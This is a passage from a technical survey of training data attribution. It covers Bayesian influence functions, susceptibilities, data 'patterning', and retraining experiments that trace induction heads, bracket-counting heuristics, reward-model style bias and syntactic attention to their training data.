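If an example's influence changes sign during training, a single total can hide most of what the example did. Suppose that "dog" lowers the final loss on "sparrow" by 0.3 through its early updates and raises it by 0.3 through its late ones. Its total influence is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing it from the whole run, even though the network did learn something about sparrows from dogs. Lee and colleagues note that this cancellation can affect methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which add up effects over training. *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* reports a similar problem within a model that repeatedly refines its internal state, where one score per example can hide opposite effects at different repetitions.

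A claim about an example's influence therefore needs to state when the network trained on the example and when the researcher measured the effect. For a bracket network, the claim "short strings favour counting" states neither. A better claim would be that extra weight on short strings between steps 2,000 and 2,500 raised log p(accept) − log p(reject) on strings like `))((` by 0.4, measured at step 2,500. The same strings might have had no effect at step 500, and the increase might have disappeared by the end of training.

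## Linking training data to internal structure with susceptibilities

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) measures how one example affects the loss on another. For a bracket network, it could show that certain strings favour counting, but not which attention heads those strings change. To identify the heads, researchers replace the loss on the second example with a measurement on one component of the network. The result is a susceptibility, which is how much that measurement changes in response to a small shift in the training data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) borrows the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in a weak applied field.

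### The response of one attention head

Let φ(w) be the rise in the average loss L when only the parameters of component C move away from their checkpoint values. The average of φ over the local posterior is proportional to the weight-refined LLC of C.

Now shift a small fraction h of the data's weight onto one token y in its context x, and let ℓ be the loss on that token. The extra weight has to come from the rest of the data, so the average loss changes by h(ℓ − L). With φ in place of f, the derivation of the BIF then gives the per-token susceptibility, leaving out a constant factor:

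χ = −Cov(φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)).

This is roughly the rate at which the LLC of C would change if the token became more common.

Suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head's parameters:

| Setting | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on token A | Rise in loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

For token A, the differences between the last rise and the average rise are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which give a covariance of 0.013 and a susceptibility of −0.013. For token B, the differences are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the susceptibility is +0.013.

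Changes to this head that damage the network overall damage its prediction of A even more, as we would expect if the head helps to predict A. The same changes make B more likely, as if the head normally made B less likely. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression. This reading applies only after subtracting each head's average over all tokens, because the raw values can all have the same sign.

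It is also only an interpretation. Baker and colleagues looked for a simple relation between the suppression they describe and the suppressing neurons that other researchers had found through direct effects on logits, but found none. They also report that susceptibilities hardly correlate with the effect of ablating the head on the same token. They present this as a sign that the measure adds new information, but it also means that a large susceptibility is weak evidence that removing the head would change the prediction.

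### A matrix of responses

A single susceptibility reveals little, but a table of them can reveal how a system is organized. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall separates region B from region C, while both share an open border with region A. Elliott and Murfet placed two probe spins in each region and computed the covariance between each probe's direction and the total spin of every region. The covariance was about 25 to 41 within a region, 11 to 16 between A and a probe in B or C, and 1 or less across the wall. Someone could infer from these numbers alone that there is a barrier between B and C.

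For a neural network, the rows of the matrix are components and the columns are tokens in their contexts. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple terms:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u has one number per component, each v has one number per token, and σ is the strength of the link between them. Take a matrix with two heads and two kinds of token:

| | Word ending | Repeated phrase |
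|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first term has strength 4 and equal numbers throughout, because both heads respond in the same direction to both kinds of token. The second has strength 2 and numbers of opposite sign, because head 1 responds more to word endings and head 2 more to repeated phrases. In a larger matrix, the heads with large positive or negative numbers in a term may form a circuit, and the tokens with such numbers may reveal the pattern in the data that the circuit handles.

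### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tried this on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. They analysed each layer separately using principal component analysis, which amounts to standardizing the values for each head and then taking a singular value decomposition.

| Principal component | Share of variance (first layer, second layer) | Contrast between tokens | Contrast between heads |
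|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings, induction tokens and closing brackets against word beginnings and spaces | None; all heads respond alike |
| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Word endings against induction tokens | The induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Mainly closing brackets against other tokens | Five heads stand out, three of which were known to help match brackets |

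In the second component, five heads were on one side and the other eleven were on the opposite side. The five were the two induction heads, two heads that attend to the previous token, and one that attends to the current token. With eight heads in a layer, random signs would produce the right split less than 1% of the time. The circuit separated in the same way in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

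The result is more impressive as a check than as a discovery. Earlier work had identified the circuit, so the researchers knew which split to look for. Otherwise, they might have ignored a component that explains 0.4% of the variance. The match in the third component is looser, and Baker and colleagues treat it as such.

### Watching the structure form

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, computed the same susceptibilities at checkpoints throughout training. This gives each token a list of 16 numbers, one per head. They mapped these lists with UMAP, an algorithm that places points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together.

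Induction tokens separated from the others on the map between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over the same period, the share of induction tokens' variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Both changes fall in the period when induction heads were already known to form in this model. The average susceptibility of induction tokens started rising earlier, around step 2,000, as did a direct measure of how strongly the two halves of the induction circuit connect.

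The map also showed an unexpected pattern in tokens that follow a long run of spaces. These tokens had split off from the rest by step 9,000, and by the end of training they formed a "spacing fin", ordered by the number of spaces before them. Wang and colleagues infer that the network learned to count spaces, but they don't explain how. UMAP can distort distances, and the fin is probably so prominent because the model's tokenizer leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

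Wang and Murfet later tested whether the training data caused the fin. When they shortened every run of spaces in the training text to one space and retrained, the tokens no longer formed a fin. They then returned to the original text and replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared for brackets. So the map's organization depends on specific patterns in the training data. But Wang and Murfet chose these two changes by looking at the map, so the tests don't show that susceptibilities can be used to calculate what to change.

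### Clusters in Pythia-14M

A model trained on more varied text should respond to many more patterns than a few principal components can show. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to those with the most similar values, and found 510 clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the cluster.

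Many clusters reflect a token's function rather than its identity. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

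Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A cluster counted as matched if a feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M, which may have affected the rate. The methods also group tokens differently, since each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features. Gordon and colleagues therefore advise against concluding much from the figure, beyond the fact that two unrelated methods found some of the same patterns.

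The Pythia-14M clusters also held together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random groups of tokens did not. Searching for clusters directly in the larger models produced fewer, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as the number of dimensions grows, so the drop probably doesn't mean that larger models have learned fewer patterns.

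### From the posterior to actual training

These findings all describe how a local posterior would respond to a change in the data. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that this differs from what a network does when training continues, and that work on susceptibilities does not address whether the response would be reproducible.

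Truong measured how reproducibly small transformers learning modular addition respond to another kind of change, a temporary increase in weight decay. Truong applied the same change to each checkpoint three times, using different batches each time. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variation in the response, and chance differences between continuations accounted for the rest. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53%. The response to a change in the data might also become less reproducible with further training, so predictions from susceptibilities need to be tested by retraining.

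Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, ran such a test. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids of filled and empty cells in which the filled cells always connect the bottom to the top. The proportion of filled cells varied across the training data. Some cells must be filled for a path to exist. The susceptibilities for the loss on those cells implied that the network would learn the path rule more easily from sparse grids. Retraining confirmed this, as networks learned to produce connected paths sooner when they saw more of the sparse grids and later when they saw more of the dense ones.

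Simpler measures, such as the loss or the size of its gradient on grids of each density, did not give the prediction as clearly, although a dot product of gradients came close to the pattern. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically vary the sampler's settings. The gap is field-wide, because susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampler as the LLC, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

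### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects the measurements. Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation to find the data that would produce a desired internal change, and they call this patterning. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of the training examples and dμ the resulting changes in the measurements. Leaving out constant factors,

dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ,

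where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix. There are usually far more examples than measurements, so many changes to the data would have the same effect, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest.

In the matrix with two heads, suppose we want to raise the measurement on head 1 by one unit and lower the one on head 2 by one unit. We add 0.5 to the weight of word endings and subtract 0.5 from the weight of repeated phrases. Raising both measurements by one unit takes only 0.25 more weight on each kind of token, because that link is twice as strong. Weak links therefore require large changes to the data, which also amplify any error in measuring those links. The equation is also a linear approximation, exact only for infinitely small changes.

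### Induction heads at four weights

If the target is a single u from the decomposition, the solution is the v paired with it. To strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet therefore only had to re-weight tokens by their scores on the second principal component. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on tokens with strongly negative scores, which are mostly induction tokens. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models at each setting.

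At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At the normal weight of 1, the models typically had one induction head and sometimes two. At weights 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and did induction more strongly, and the models trained at 4 often had three. The models trained at weight 1 still had the lowest loss on ordinary text, even though their induction circuits were weaker than those of the models trained at 2 and 4.

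Lee, Smith and colleagues had found that extra weight on induction tokens at the very start of training delayed the formation of the heads. Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight throughout training, so its later benefit may have outweighed any early harm.

The result at weight 0 is not surprising, since those models were not rewarded for predicting the tokens that induction heads predict well. A simple filter for repeated pairs of tokens might have had a similar effect with almost no computation, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. None of the four settings re-weighted a comparable set of other tokens, which would have shown how specific the effect was. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

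### Choosing between counting and nesting

The bracket task is a harder test because the counting and nesting solutions give every training string the same label, so reweighting the strings can't favour one solution just by rewarding its answers.

Here the two measurements are the LLC of a network that counts and the LLC of one that checks nesting. If the two have the same loss, singular learning theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower value. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the LLC for nesting and raise it for counting. The matrix has two rows, one for each solution, and a column for each training string. If the two rows are equally long, the pseudo-inverse gives each string a change in weight proportional to

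(susceptibility for counting) − (susceptibility for nesting).

A string with a large positive gap makes counting more complex relative to nesting and should push training towards nesting. A large negative gap should do the opposite.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. For each string, they averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks closest to Nested and over the three closest to Equal-Count, then looked at the strings whose two averages differed most. Two recognizable types stood out among those labelled "not nested".

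| Type | Example | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | Expected to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | rejects | rejects | counting |
| Almost equal | `))((((` | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | rejects | rejects | nesting |

An almost nested string is a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end. An almost equal string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its running balance is below zero at least as often as above it.

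They then generated new strings of each type and built two modified training sets. In the first, they replaced 36,600 ordinary "not nested" strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. In the second, they removed 67,100 ordinary "not nested" strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They trained 100 new networks on each modified set and 100 on the original, using ten starting points and ten data orders. They then tested the networks on the excluded strings, such as `))((`.

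| Training set | Average share of excluded strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned to count when trained with more almost nested strings. Training with more almost equal strings shifted the results towards nesting, though many networks still counted. Wang and Murfet attribute this weaker effect to almost equal strings already being more common. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and about 500 are almost nested.

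### A correct result from a failed prediction

The theory also predicts how the LLCs will change, and Wang and Murfet checked this on 15 of the original networks. As intended, adding the almost nested strings raised the LLC substantially for the networks close to Nested and hardly changed it for those that count.

The almost equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of networks that count. Instead, the LLC fell for all the networks, and furthest for those close to Nested. Nesting still became simpler relative to counting, so the new networks moved in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear approximation. This is plausible because almost equal strings made up more than two thirds of the "not nested" examples in the new set.

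Another possible reason lies in the strings themselves, and it would need its own test. Li and colleagues found that networks with heads that pick out positions with a negative balance tended to end up rejecting the excluded strings. An almost equal string has many such positions, so a network like that should reject it easily. In an almost nested string, the balance goes negative only at the last two positions. This difference would explain why almost equal strings made nesting simpler and almost nested strings made it more complex, even if the LLC of counting did not rise.

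The retraining result is strong evidence that data can select a heuristic. The comparison uses 100 networks per training set, and the added strings don't directly indicate how to label `))((`. A further control with repeated copies of random strings could have ruled out an effect of the repetition itself, but repetition alone seems unlikely to push the networks in opposite directions.

The experiment supports the method less well as a general way to find origins. The networks were tiny, and the researchers already had examples of both solutions whose susceptibilities they could measure. Someone who has only a network that counts, and doesn't know what the alternative would look like inside, can't compute the gap. The experiment also doesn't explain why some of the original networks learned to count. Adding 36,600 almost nested strings makes counting nearly certain, but the few hundred in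 the original data may have had little to do with those networks' counting. Retraining without them would settle that.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

Until recently, patterning had worked only in small networks on simple tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model built from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers train them on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The better response is often the longer one, so these models tend to learn the heuristic that long, heavily formatted answers are good.

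The researchers measured this with RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy part, and the wrong answer does in the Hard part. They computed how each training pair affected the loss on each part, solved for weights on the pairs that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained with five seeds.

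| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Patterned weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 while overall accuracy barely changed, so the model relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, so they must reflect something about the training pairs and not just one network.

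Wang and colleagues also used the weights to trace why the retrained model did much worse on some safety questions. They attributed most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The experiment takes patterning well beyond tiny models, and it didn't require a second network that already had the desired solution. But they measured benchmark losses rather than attention heads or other components, so the experiment shows that the data changed how much the model relied on style without showing which internal structures changed.

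## Testing a proposed origin by retraining

Influence scores and susceptibilities estimate what would happen if the training data changed, so the direct way to check them is to change the data and train again. Retraining can confirm an effect without confirming the reason for it. Wang and Murfet, for example, shifted bracket networks towards nesting, but one of the predicted changes in the LLC went the wrong way. Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could find a training procedure with a desired result by trying enough configurations, and still not know why it works.

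### Designing the test

Suppose a researcher suspects that short strings made a bracket network count. A careful test has six steps.

1. Write down which measurements should change, in which direction and by which training step.
2. Restart from a checkpoint saved before the heuristic formed, with the original optimizer state, seed and data order. Rerun this stretch once without any change, to see how closely the run repeats itself.
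3. Remove the suspected strings or add copies of them. Masking a string's gradient removes its effect on the update and leaves every other string in its original batch.
4. Make an equally large change using random strings. A stricter control uses strings that match the suspected ones on obvious features, such as the label.
5. Measure both the mechanism and the behaviour at several checkpoints, and train for long enough to see whether any difference lasts.
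6. Repeat everything with new starting parameters and data orders.

The last step can take many runs. Suppose networks learn to count in 50% of ordinary runs and in 20% of runs without the short strings. With 10 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 20 percentage points, so a real difference of 30 points could be mistaken for chance. With 50 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 9 points, and a 30-point difference is easy to distinguish from chance.

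The third step also involves choosing whether to remove data, change their weight slightly or replace one mixture of data with another. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish these changes in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. An estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others. For example, removing 10,000 short strings leaves less data, while replacing them with long strings keeps the amount the same but adds something new.

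| Result of retraining, compared with the control | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the data prevents the heuristic | The data are necessary in this set-up |
| Removing the data delays the heuristic | The data affect the timing, but other data can also produce the heuristic |
| Removing the data changes nothing | The data played no part, or similar data took their place |
| Adding copies makes the heuristic form sooner | The data contribute, but may not be enough by themselves |
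| Adding the data produces the heuristic where it never formed before | The data are sufficient, given the rest of the set-up |
| The same change works in one period but not in another | The effect depends on what the network has already learned |

Deleting the worked examples in the arithmetic experiment gave the first of these results, since the model then solved none of the test problems.

Removal may also have little effect because the researcher removed the wrong unit of data, such as whole documents when the cause lies in particular tokens. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic language in Pythia-160M. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. The document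 scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then separated these and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

### Tracing one attention head to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied much of this procedure to attention heads in the four smallest Pythia models (14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters). It used the classical influence function with EK-FAC, but restricted it to one head at a time, so the gradients and the Hessian cover only that head's parameters. A high score means that giving the sample more weight should raise f, a measure of how well the head performs its function. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token to copy, measured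 on random sequences that repeat. For a previous-token head, which supplies the information that an induction head needs, f is the average attention to the preceding token.

The restriction greatly reduces the computation, but it leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head, but the induction head's score doesn't include this effect. The method also has to start from a known component. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) names this as a limitation, and adds that the method ranks samples but doesn't show what the influential ones have in common.

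Scoring all of Pythia's training data would have taken too much compute, so Chen, Luo and Pan scored every sample from the window in which the heads form. For the induction head in Pythia-14M, this meant 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained each model through its window in two ways, masking the gradients of the highest-scoring samples or inserting extra copies of them at a chosen point, such as step 900. The changes involved about 10% of the samples or fewer, except for the induction head in Pythia-160M, where the inserted copies came to 12%.

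At all four sizes and for both kinds of head, removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating the samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The main measurement was the prefix-matching score, the attention a head gives to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. That score measures only where a head attends, so the induction head in Pythia-14M was also ablated to measure how much the correct token's logit fell. The two measurements rose together and responded to the data changes in the same way.

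### LaTeX, XML and synthetic repetition

The most influential samples for the induction heads were highly repetitive. Many were LaTeX, XML or program code, and some appeared to be garbage, such as a long run of "AczgAczgAczg". Training on text like this strongly favors copying, because the next token is often the one that followed the same token a few lines earlier.

Plain repetition doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Chen, Luo and Pan built a stricter control from samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area, and how predictable the text was. The samples with high influence scores still had a larger effect. They may contain repetition over longer distances, which short token sequences wouldn't capture.

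Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened the model's other induction heads, but had much lower scores for most heads of other kinds. So the samples seem to promote induction in general rather than one particular head.

To test the role of repetition more directly, they generated new text. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for Pythia-14M and had a language model describe the patterns in them, which gave about 900 distinct templates. The language model then wrote short programs to fill the templates with new content. They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of the resulting samples into each model's training.

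| Model | Induction score without synthetic data | With synthetic data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The new samples kept the structure and changed the content, so this is better evidence for the role of repetition than a list of top-ranked documents. It also partly answers the complaint that the scores don't show what the samples have in common. However, templates from Pythia-160M's own influential samples raised its score by only 2.6%, much less than templates from the smallest model did. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the same patterns matter at every size, but that doesn't explain why the larger model's own patterns worked so poorly.

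### Delayed but not prevented

The scores in the table come from the end of each training interval, so they show which model was further along at that point. They don't show that synthetic data made the heads permanently stronger. In the experiments with natural data, the altered runs ended with similar scores whether Chen, Luo and Pan had removed the influential samples or duplicated them.

The removal and duplication experiments show that these samples affect how fast induction heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the removal experiments as evidence that the samples are necessary and the duplication experiments as evidence that they are sufficient. Both words are too strong, because the heads still formed without the samples, only later, and the duplicated samples were added to ordinary training data that produces induction heads anyway. They themselves say that the eventual formation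 of the heads depends on the training data as a whole.

Influential samples were spread evenly over the window the researchers analysed, although they had also expected that a sudden rise in induction might follow the arrival of particular data. They replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of Pythia-14M's training with influential samples from earlier or later steps, and these worked about as well. Random replacements did clearly worse. Since the supply of useful data was steady, the sudden rise must come from how the network learns.

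In another run, they masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose. Random masking keeps the mixture the same, so this result doesn't show that the influential samples hardly matter. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each batch remain, with roughly the usual share of LaTeX and XML, so their average gradient is noisier but points in about the same direction as before. The heads therefore need far less data than the model normally gets, but this run can't show whether they need repetitive data.

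In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, duplicating the influential samples lowered the induction score before raising it. Chen, Luo and Pan regard the dip as a sign of faster formation. It also resembles the delay that Lee, Smith and colleagues found when they put extra weight on induction tokens too early. In Pythia-160M, some heads grew weaker after an intervention and others grew stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and a researcher who followed only that head would have concluded that the model had lost much of its ability to copy. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1.

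Chen, Luo and Pan retrained with Pythia's original seed and data order, which is the right choice for explaining those four runs but doesn't show how much the delay would vary in other runs. They also traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them, so the tracing scores are the only evidence for models of that size.

### Removing the reward for copying

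Testing whether repetition is necessary requires removing nearly all of it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) approximated this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* without deleting any text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, using Pythia's settings, and left a token out of the loss whenever the pair it formed with the preceding token had already occurred in the context. The model still received these tokens as input, but it was not trained to predict them. They made up 31.7% of the training data.

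Their control masked equally many tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, they asked each model to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy at copying |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Random tokens | 93.5% |
| Tokens that copying could predict | 13.3% |

The control rules out the amount of masking as the explanation. At the end of training (step 19,900), the masked model was still 66% less accurate at copying than the ordinary one, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. Some induction heads still formed, perhaps because the model could learn copying from near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space. When Şahin and colleagues also masked tokens that closely resembled earlier ones, copying accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's. Together with the Pythia experiments, this suggests that repetition as a whole is very nearly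 necessary for strong induction heads, although no small set of samples is.

Results from the same models cast doubt on another of Chen, Luo and Pan's conclusions, that induction heads support in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text, such as a few worked examples, to do a task. They measured it as the drop in loss between the first 50 tokens of a text and the 500th. This measure rose and fell with the induction heads, which they took as causal evidence for their conclusion.

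Şahin and colleagues separated tasks that a model can solve by copying from tasks that require a new answer, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the masked model 19.5%. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the masked model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Yet by the usual drop-in-loss measure, the masked model seemed to get worse at using context during training. That measure mostly reflects copying, because so much of ordinary text repeats. Changing the data for induction heads therefore changes how well a model copies from its context, but these results don't show that it changes how well the model uses context in general. The main comparison uses one seed, with two supplementary runs.

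### Sentences that select a grammatical rule

The most direct retraining evidence on heuristics in language comes from Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, a task for which the models could learn either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

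As in the bracket task, the training questions left out every sentence on which the rules disagree. The models were also trained to repeat statements, and Qin and colleagues could include any kind of sentence in this second task without revealing which rule was right for questions. They compared three training sets, with 50 seeds each. The first had no statements to repeat. The second had only right-branching statements, in which any extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The third had only centre-embedded statements, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing.

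Every network was perfect on ordinary test questions. None of the networks trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, while networks trained with them strongly favoured it. The right-branching set is a good control because it has the same repetition task with a different sentence structure. So in this set-up, centre-embedded statements are necessary for learning the hierarchical rule, and adding them is usually sufficient.

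Qin and colleagues suggest that this results from the demands of repeating a sentence. In a right-branching sentence, each verb comes soon after its subject, so the network can predict it from nearby words. When a clause of variable length separates the subject from the verb, the network does better by tracking the sentence's structure, which it can then use for questions too. They did not examine the networks' components, so this explanation remains untested. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result without any repetition task.

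Mixtures of the two kinds of statement had less predictable effects.

| Share of centre-embedded statements | Rule applied to questions where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | Neither; accuracy is near the 25% expected from guessing |
| 1% | The linear rule, consistently |
| 90% | Differs between seeds; stable runs end near 0% or 100% accuracy |
| 99% | The hierarchical rule, but much less reliably than at 100% |
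| 100% | Mostly the hierarchical rule |

If a researcher removed the last 1% of centre-embedded statements from a network's training data, the network would stop following the linear rule. A larger share of these statements has the opposite effect, so this result doesn't show that they taught the linear rule. A statement's effect depends on the rest of the data, so a single score for each statement can't capture it.

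The variety of the statements mattered as well as their number. Qin and colleagues held the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and changed only how many distinct sentence structures they contained. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the disagreement questions fluctuated during training and differed between seeds. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Removing half of the statements at random would leave most of the structures in place and might not change the rule the networks learn, but removing the same number by eliminating whole structures could.

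On the original data set, which mixes both kinds of statement, all the runs that Qin and colleagues plotted began by following the linear rule completely. Many moved towards the hierarchical rule, often with large swings, only after the training loss had levelled off. A test that ended when the loss stopped falling would have missed this change. The networks had four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks.

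### Blocking a component while the network learns

Removing a sample removes its effect on every component at once. To test whether one component has to form before another, researchers can keep the data unchanged and interfere with the first one during training.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tests a proposed origin by retraining BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Early in training, around step 20,000, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly developed syntactic attention, meaning that they focused on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered ungrammatical one.

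The order suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible, but both could result from something else. Ablating the heads in a finished model wouldn't settle the matter, because a network can come to rely on a component that it could have learned to do without. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the attention between grammatically related words).

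A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the model's grammar never improved suddenly, which supports the view that the sudden improvement depends on syntactic attention. But the penalized model was worse in general, and the penalty also discourages any other use of attention between related words, so part of the drop in BLiMP accuracy may come from these effects. The model's accuracy of 0.67 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it must have learned some grammar another way.

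The result depended on the penalty's timing. A short penalty at the start made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. After a long penalty, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. The models did worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, while the network was learning an alternative way of predicting words. The small advantage of the brief penalty faded with longer training. All these runs used the same data, so the differences come from what the network had already learned before the later updates.

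### Clamping parts of a circuit

A penalty only discourages a component. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more exact method they call clamping. They replaced one part of a network's computation with the ideal result from the first training step onwards, and watched how the rest learned.

A two-layer transformer saw two images, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. It had to give the matching label. At first, it chose between the two labels at random. After a long plateau, it suddenly learned the task as induction heads formed.

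To see why several slowly improving parts can produce a sudden jump, consider a simplified version of their toy model. A network multiplies three parameters a, b and c and should output 1, so its loss is ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which gradient descent raises a is proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc.

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. The target output is the same in both cases, but an update barely improves a while b and c are small. With the clamp, a approaches 1 smoothly, whereas without it all three barely move for a long time and then rise together.

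Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like a, b and c.

| Part held at its ideal value | How the rest of the network learned |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and the matching of images | Smoothly, with no plateau |
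| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Almost smoothly |

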